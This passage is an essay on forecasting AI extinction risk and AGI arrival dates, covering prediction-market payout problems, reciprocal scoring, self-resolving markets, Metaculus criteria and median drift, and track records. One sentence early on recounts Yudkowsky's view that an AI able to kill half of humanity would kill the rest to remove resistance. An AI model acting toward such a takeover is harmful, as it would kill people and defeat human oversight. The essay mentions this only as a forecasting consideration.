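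More traders would improve the prices but wouldn't show that a power law applies to AI. Yudkowsky and others expect AI to kill either almost nobody or everyone, because an AI able to kill half of humanity could probably kill the rest and would have reason to, so that nobody was left to resist it. If they are right, a small disaster is little evidence about the chance of a total one. A Manifold user asked Yudkowsky what would make the outcome jump so suddenly from one extreme to the other. This is the central disagreement, and a trader has to settle it before extrapolating from these markets. The markets are also hard to resolve. If someone uses AI to design a virus that kills ten million people, it isn't obvious that AI caused the disaster, and Scrooge McDuck had not decided whether it would count.

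### Judges in 2100

Fox suggested betting on what better-informed people will believe later. Isaac King's Manifold market, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, applies this idea to AI. In 2100, King or a successor will ask what probability people in 2023 should have given to extinction, or something worse, from AI before 2075. The question will go to philosophers, AI professionals, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on short-run questions) and perhaps superintelligences. The market had 17 traders and stood at 38%. Because the answer can be high even if humanity survives, a worried trader can buy YES and hope to be paid.

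A commenter predicted that hindsight bias among the survivors would be "enormous". Another user replied that people have managed to estimate the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis without much of it. But even unbiased survivors could give the wrong answer. Suppose that in 2023 AI was equally likely to be hard to control, with a 90% chance of doom, or easy to control, with a 10% chance. The correct estimate in 2023 was then 50%. Survival is nine times more likely if AI was easy to control, so survivors who learned nothing else would be 90% confident that it was. If they answered with their own estimate of how dangerous AI had been, they would say 18%. To answer King's question correctly, they would have to ignore the evidence of their survival.

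Another Manifold market is designed to remove the effect of survival from its payout. Experts in 2100 will describe their estimate with a beta distribution, a curve over possible probabilities of survival whose shape depends on two numbers. If both numbers are 1, every probability is equally likely and the average is 50%. Seeing humanity survive once adds 1 to the first number, which raises the average to 67%, so the market subtracts 1 from that number before paying out. This corrects for survival itself, but not for what the experts will have learned by 2100 about how AI was built and how it behaved. Only three people had traded, and their mana may be tied up for most of a century.

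### Predicting other forecasters

Peer scoring avoids the wait by comparing forecasts with one another instead of with the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which forecasters earn more the better they predict what other forecasters will say. According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, this might produce honest answers because teams that can't confer need some way to coordinate. If each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious one to choose.

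Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with known outcomes. They randomly assigned some forecasters to it and others to an ordinary proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. That is good evidence for questions on which people share most of the same information. It's less reassuring for extinction, where a forecaster who privately believes 20% but expects everyone else to say 1% scores best by saying 1%. If that forecaster has information the others lack, the rule rewards them for withholding it.

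The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions. Its 169 superforecasters and subject experts argued in teams and tried to persuade one another. For extinction caused by AI before 2100, Longterm Wiki gives a median of 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters who answered and 3% among the experts, 29 of whom were AI specialists. Months of debate did little to close this eightfold gap. People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. They may have been better judges, but people with typical opinions also have an advantage in guessing what others will say.

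By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
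| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four questions favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by between two and four to 1. Together they would favour it by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the true ratio is probably closer to that of a single question. This gives some reason to discount the superforecasters' 0.38%, if they thought extinction unlikely because they expected slow progress. It doesn't show that the experts' 3% is right, because people can agree on how fast AI will improve and disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

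Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so picking the best short-run forecasters wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, proposed a market that pays people according to a later forecast. Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few traders receive a flat fee. Each of the others receives

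f ln(q/q₀) + (1 − f) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)),

where q₀ is the forecast they found, q is the one they left and f is the final one. A trader who moves the forecast from 10% to 20% gains 0.13 if it ends at 30% and loses 0.08 if it ends at 5%. If f were replaced by 1 for extinction and 0 for survival, this would be an ordinary log score. The final forecast can stand in for the outcome because the last trader has seen all the earlier forecasts and knows something more besides.

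The flat fee is meant to stop traders from manipulating the final forecast. Agreement on a confident forecast pays better than agreement on an uncertain one, so traders paid by the final forecast would want to make it more extreme. Those whose forecasts influenced it could do this by misleading the last trader. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last k traders the flat fee and pay only the earlier ones by the final forecast. They prove that if k is large enough, honest forecasting is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who expects all the others to be honest does worse by lying. With a smaller k, a trader can gain only a little by lying.

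Their proof assumes that traders are fully rational and risk-neutral, start with the same beliefs, and each hold a reasonably informative piece of evidence that is independent of the others' given the true answer. If each trader has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, their formula requires about 45 later traders to guarantee that a lie would shift the expected final forecast by no more than one percentage point. If the clue is right only 55% of the time, it requires about 460. Clues about extinction are probably weak, and few extinction markets on Manifold have that many traders. It is even less realistic to assume that traders start with the same beliefs, since the tournament's participants debated the same evidence for months and still disagreed.

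Honest forecasting is one equilibrium, but so is everyone repeating the previous forecast, since nobody gains by being the only one to change it. Srinivasan and colleagues note that repeating pays zero, less than honest forecasting does, so traders have a reason to avoid it. People who care about the published number more than the payment are harder to deal with. If 10 of 100 traders want to exaggerate the risk, there is about a one in ten chance that one of them makes the final forecast and sets everyone else's payment. The outcome never rewards traders for correcting a manipulator, as it eventually would on an ordinary market. Averaging several final forecasts would help. So would ending with a group of trusted forecasters, but the market would then depend on whoever chose the group.

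*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the simpler design, a market that pays out at its own closing price, as a bubble with no fundamental value. The review discusses one market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which its organisers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but its traders had thought they were betting on the results, so their success isn't evidence that self-resolving markets work.

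Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, tested the simpler design. They expected traders to take each question at face value, since its content is the only thing everyone in the market has in common. Six people, four students in Canterbury and two professionals in Melbourne, traded on markets that were identical except that half settled on real events and half on their own closing price. Trading was very similar in both, but Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say six participants are too few for statistical conclusions. The experiment also didn't test what would happen if some traders badly wanted the public to see a higher or lower number, as some traders on AI extinction surely would.

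## Are Metaculus's AGI dates good evidence?

Metaculus can score a forecast of when AGI arrives as long as its users survive the arrival, so the payout problem is much smaller here than on extinction. It doesn't disappear. If AGI kills everyone soon after it appears, nobody gets a score, and a forecaster who cares only about points should leave such cases out. Metaculus users think early AGI is more dangerous, so leaving them out favours later dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in the late 2020s or in the 2030s, and accepts the Metaculus estimates from early 2025 of a 50% existential risk in the first case and 29% in the second. Even if all of that risk were immediate extinction, the best report for a survivors-only score would give the earlier period

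(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.71) = 41%

instead of 50%. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, describes a milder bias in the same direction: if AI makes everyone unimaginably rich, a reward for having predicted it is worth less.

The length of the questions biases forecasts the other way, toward earlier dates. Both of Metaculus' main AGI questions can stay open until about 2200, and a forecaster who correctly says 2120 won't live to see the score. Someone who wants points in their own lifetime therefore has an incentive to leave out the late dates too. Both biases are small compared with the disagreement over what the dates refer to.

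### The listed tests

The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single AI system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person, at the level that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- answer 90% of a hard set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun;
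- match a 75th-percentile student on SAT maths from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to expose it as a machine. The system must also answer questions well across many academic fields, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and, when given a suitable robot body, assemble a complicated model car from the instructions.

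A public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers can settle either question. Our World in Data (2023) reproduced the weak AGI question's rule for disputes, under which the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the wording of the harder question, lists such a vote as a third way to settle it. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the successful system, so either question could resolve long after that date.

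An AI can be far more capable than these tests suggest and still fail one of them. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Almost nobody had predicted such progress, as Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. But the solution doesn't show whether the same system could learn Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours, and companies have little commercial reason to find out. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet M500 on NO, citing that game and the requirement for a single system. The SAT condition is also a problem because developers rarely disclose their training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten exams.

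The Turing test may be the hardest condition to settle. A judge can identify most chatbots by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because they refuse and lecture the judge, and developers may never want to train that behaviour away. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) had five forecasters and resolved "Ambiguous", so there is no official winner to compare against. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed at 60% by December 2024 but had not yet been resolved.

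The tests can also be too easy. They are all short, so a system might pass them all and still be unable to do an office job for a month. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders gave a 76% chance that the harder question will resolve because of an AI that the market's creator wouldn't call AGI. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum suspect that many Metaculus users skip the criteria and forecast their own idea of AGI. Nobody has measured how many do. If it's a large share, the median mixes answers to different questions, and learning more about the tests wouldn't fix that.

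### Two years away for eighteen months

Both dates fell steeply in 2022. The weak AGI median was 2042 early that year and had fallen to 18 October 2025 by the time a Manifold user opened a market on whether "weak AGI" would arrive by the end of 2025. The general AI median fell from 2052 to 2035 by the middle of 2022. The later figures below are medians, with the range of the middle half of forecasts in brackets.

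| Read | Weak AGI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 (September 2025 – October 2029) | January 2032 (July 2027 – April 2043) |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 – May 2030) | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) |
| Early 2026 | February 2028 (August 2026 – February 2032) | – |
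| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |

In December 2024, in July 2025 and at each later reading up to June 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI in about two years. The median date for general AI was less steady. It moved nearly two years earlier between December 2024 and February 2025, then returned to 2033 by October. After the June 2026 reading, both dates moved earlier, weak AGI by nine months and general AI by more than two years. Both questions were still open at the latest reading, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters respectively.

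In December 2025, Manifold's copy of the general AI question had an expected year of about 2036, three years later than Metaculus's median that autumn. The two figures may be consistent, because an expected year is a mean, which a few very late dates can raise.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026, gives a much later date. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must then agree that such a system exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters say 2047.

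The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the experts' conditional forecast reaches 62.5%. Their conditional median is 2050 and their 75% mark is 2065, so a straight line between the two gives about 2057.

The strict definition explains part of the gap between the panel and Metaculus, but the choice of forecasters matters too. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who used Metaculus' definition gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, when Metaculus' own median was around 2040. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting group that includes Sempere, gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. Forecasters with good records on short-run questions therefore disagreed by almost two decades about when the chance of AGI would reach 25%.

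### The quarrel over drift

A good forecast already accounts for the news the forecaster expects. Someone who is sure they'll say 2035 next year should say 2035 now. In April 2022, after Metaculus' AGI date had moved five years earlier, Yudkowsky complained on Twitter about people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether Metaculus would do better by predicting what its own forecast would be in three years. He mocked its users again in May, when the date moved earlier after DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm.

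In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) replied that Yudkowsky had no scored record to compare with Metaculus's. Jotto999 argued that a track record needs many forecasts made in advance, with numerical probabilities and outcomes that people can agree on. Yudkowsky had said only that his median for AGI was probably well before 2050, and that he thought naming particular years harmed clear thinking. Jotto999 did credit him for betting with Caplan.

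Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Yudkowsky could call one unusually hard estimate wrong without first proving himself as a forecaster, just as a physicist could without beating Metaculus on elections. Bensinger pointed out that Yudkowsky made his remark about 2050 before Metaculus's date moved from 2052 to 2035, though he considered this only slight evidence without a full set of probabilities. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that Yudkowsky had repeatedly presented himself as a better predictor than other people and used this to dismiss their arguments. Bensinger is right about disputing a single estimate, but the larger claim that Metaculus users update badly in general needs evidence.

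Predictable movement in a forecast doesn't by itself show that the forecast is irrational. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) points out that today's probability only has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, about 29%, the median arrival date is two years away. Each year then has a 71% chance of passing without AGI, and whenever one does, a perfectly rational forecaster moves the median a year later.

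The weak AGI question behaved much like this between December 2024 and June 2026. The December 2024 forecasts implied roughly a 40% chance of weak AGI within 18 months. If those months had passed without weak AGI or any other news, the remaining probability would have had a median in early 2029. The actual median in June 2026 was June 2028. The date moved later by less than the passage of time alone would have moved it, which suggests that news about AI made forecasters expect faster progress.

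Lewis's argument doesn't explain why the date came closer in 2022. The criteria may partly explain it. David Johnston, a forecaster who answered Jotto999's post, had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and video games in one system. After Gato did so, he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought Metaculus should have moved sooner, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. The direction of changes wasn't always easy to predict either. The general AI median went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, and later returned to 2038.

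A crowd's combined forecast can also update slowly even when none of its members do. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes how a few new forecasters arrive each day and pull the combined figure towards the latest news, while other users leave old forecasts in place. Vasco Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023) tested for this kind of error with a method from economics. For a rational forecaster, the squared changes in a probability should add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p). For example, a forecast that goes straight from 50% to 100% has a squared change of 0.25 and loses 0.25 of uncertainty. If forecasts update too slowly, the squared changes should total less than the fall in uncertainty. On 199 AI questions, Grilo found that they were slightly larger, at 0.022 against 0.014, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The test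 therefore does not support Yudkowsky's charge, though it is too weak to rule it out.

### How accurate have such forecasts been?

Grilo also collected data on Metaculus's accuracy at different times before a question resolved. The table shows mean Brier scores for the community prediction in 2023, with the number of questions in brackets. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

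| Time before resolution | All questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
| 1 month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
| 3 years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| 5 years | 0.278 (8) | – |

Metaculus users did well on most subjects up to three years ahead. Their five-year score was worse than saying 50% every time, but it covers only eight questions, too few to conclude much. On AI, the community prediction was little better than saying 50% even six months ahead. The weighted forecast that Metaculus has since retired did better on AI, scoring 0.168 across the life of the questions against the community's 0.237 (lower is better), so some users apparently knew more than the community prediction reflected. All these scores come from yes-or-no questions, and Grilo didn't measure the accuracy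 of forecast dates.

Sempere gives several reasons why skill on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Forecasters can't practise on questions that take decades to resolve. They may also have learned that things usually change more slowly than people expect, a rule that works much less well over twenty years than over six months. Track records can also favour people who ignore rare disasters, as Armstrong feared markets would. For example, a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year has a 55% chance of not happening in 30 years. But Sempere also cites a study in which experts forecast slow-moving political trends 25 years ahead with a Brier score of 0.07.

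Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054.

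Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, gave a 5% chance to AI solving a Millennium Problem that year. One such miss proves little, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of a problem. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, though he adds that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain. Many of the misses also share a cause, so, as with the 2022 tournament's AI questions, they count for less than their number suggests. Todd, for example, says he was unsure in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and it did. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now.

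Metaculus forecasters have also made the opposite error, so underestimates of AI progress don't clearly justify moving the AGI dates earlier. They once gave an even chance that a system would meet the weak AGI criteria by October 2025, but the question was still open in the second half of 2026. They may have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, but expected too early a date for somebody to demonstrate all four tests in one system. Evidence of the first mistake doesn't show how far to correct for the second. That evidence is more relevant to the panel's 2050 date, because the panel's definition concerns ability at work. The same panellists expected AI to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and a model reached three hours before the survey had closed.

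### The case for using the dates

Metaculus's dates have the advantage that anyone can check them, whereas most people who talk about AGI never say what would prove them wrong. The criteria are public and the old medians stay on record, so readers can see that the median for general AI moved from 2052 to 2030 in under five years. The middle half of the forecasts is more useful than the median for making plans. For general AI, it ran from 2028 to 2036 at the latest reading, with another quarter of the probability after 2036.

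Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends, gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23 when it combined judgement-based forecasts in a review of AGI timelines, more than it gave several well-known individual researchers but less than it gave Samotsvety. Epoch set these weights by judgement too, but 0.23 seems reasonable for a forecast with no track record at this range. A critic in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* wanted the weight nearer zero, because nobody has shown that crowds can forecast something so distant and unprecedented. The reply was that the usual alternatives, a Twitter feed or a newspaper opinion piece, have no better record, and that people should stop using Metaculus as soon as they find a better source.
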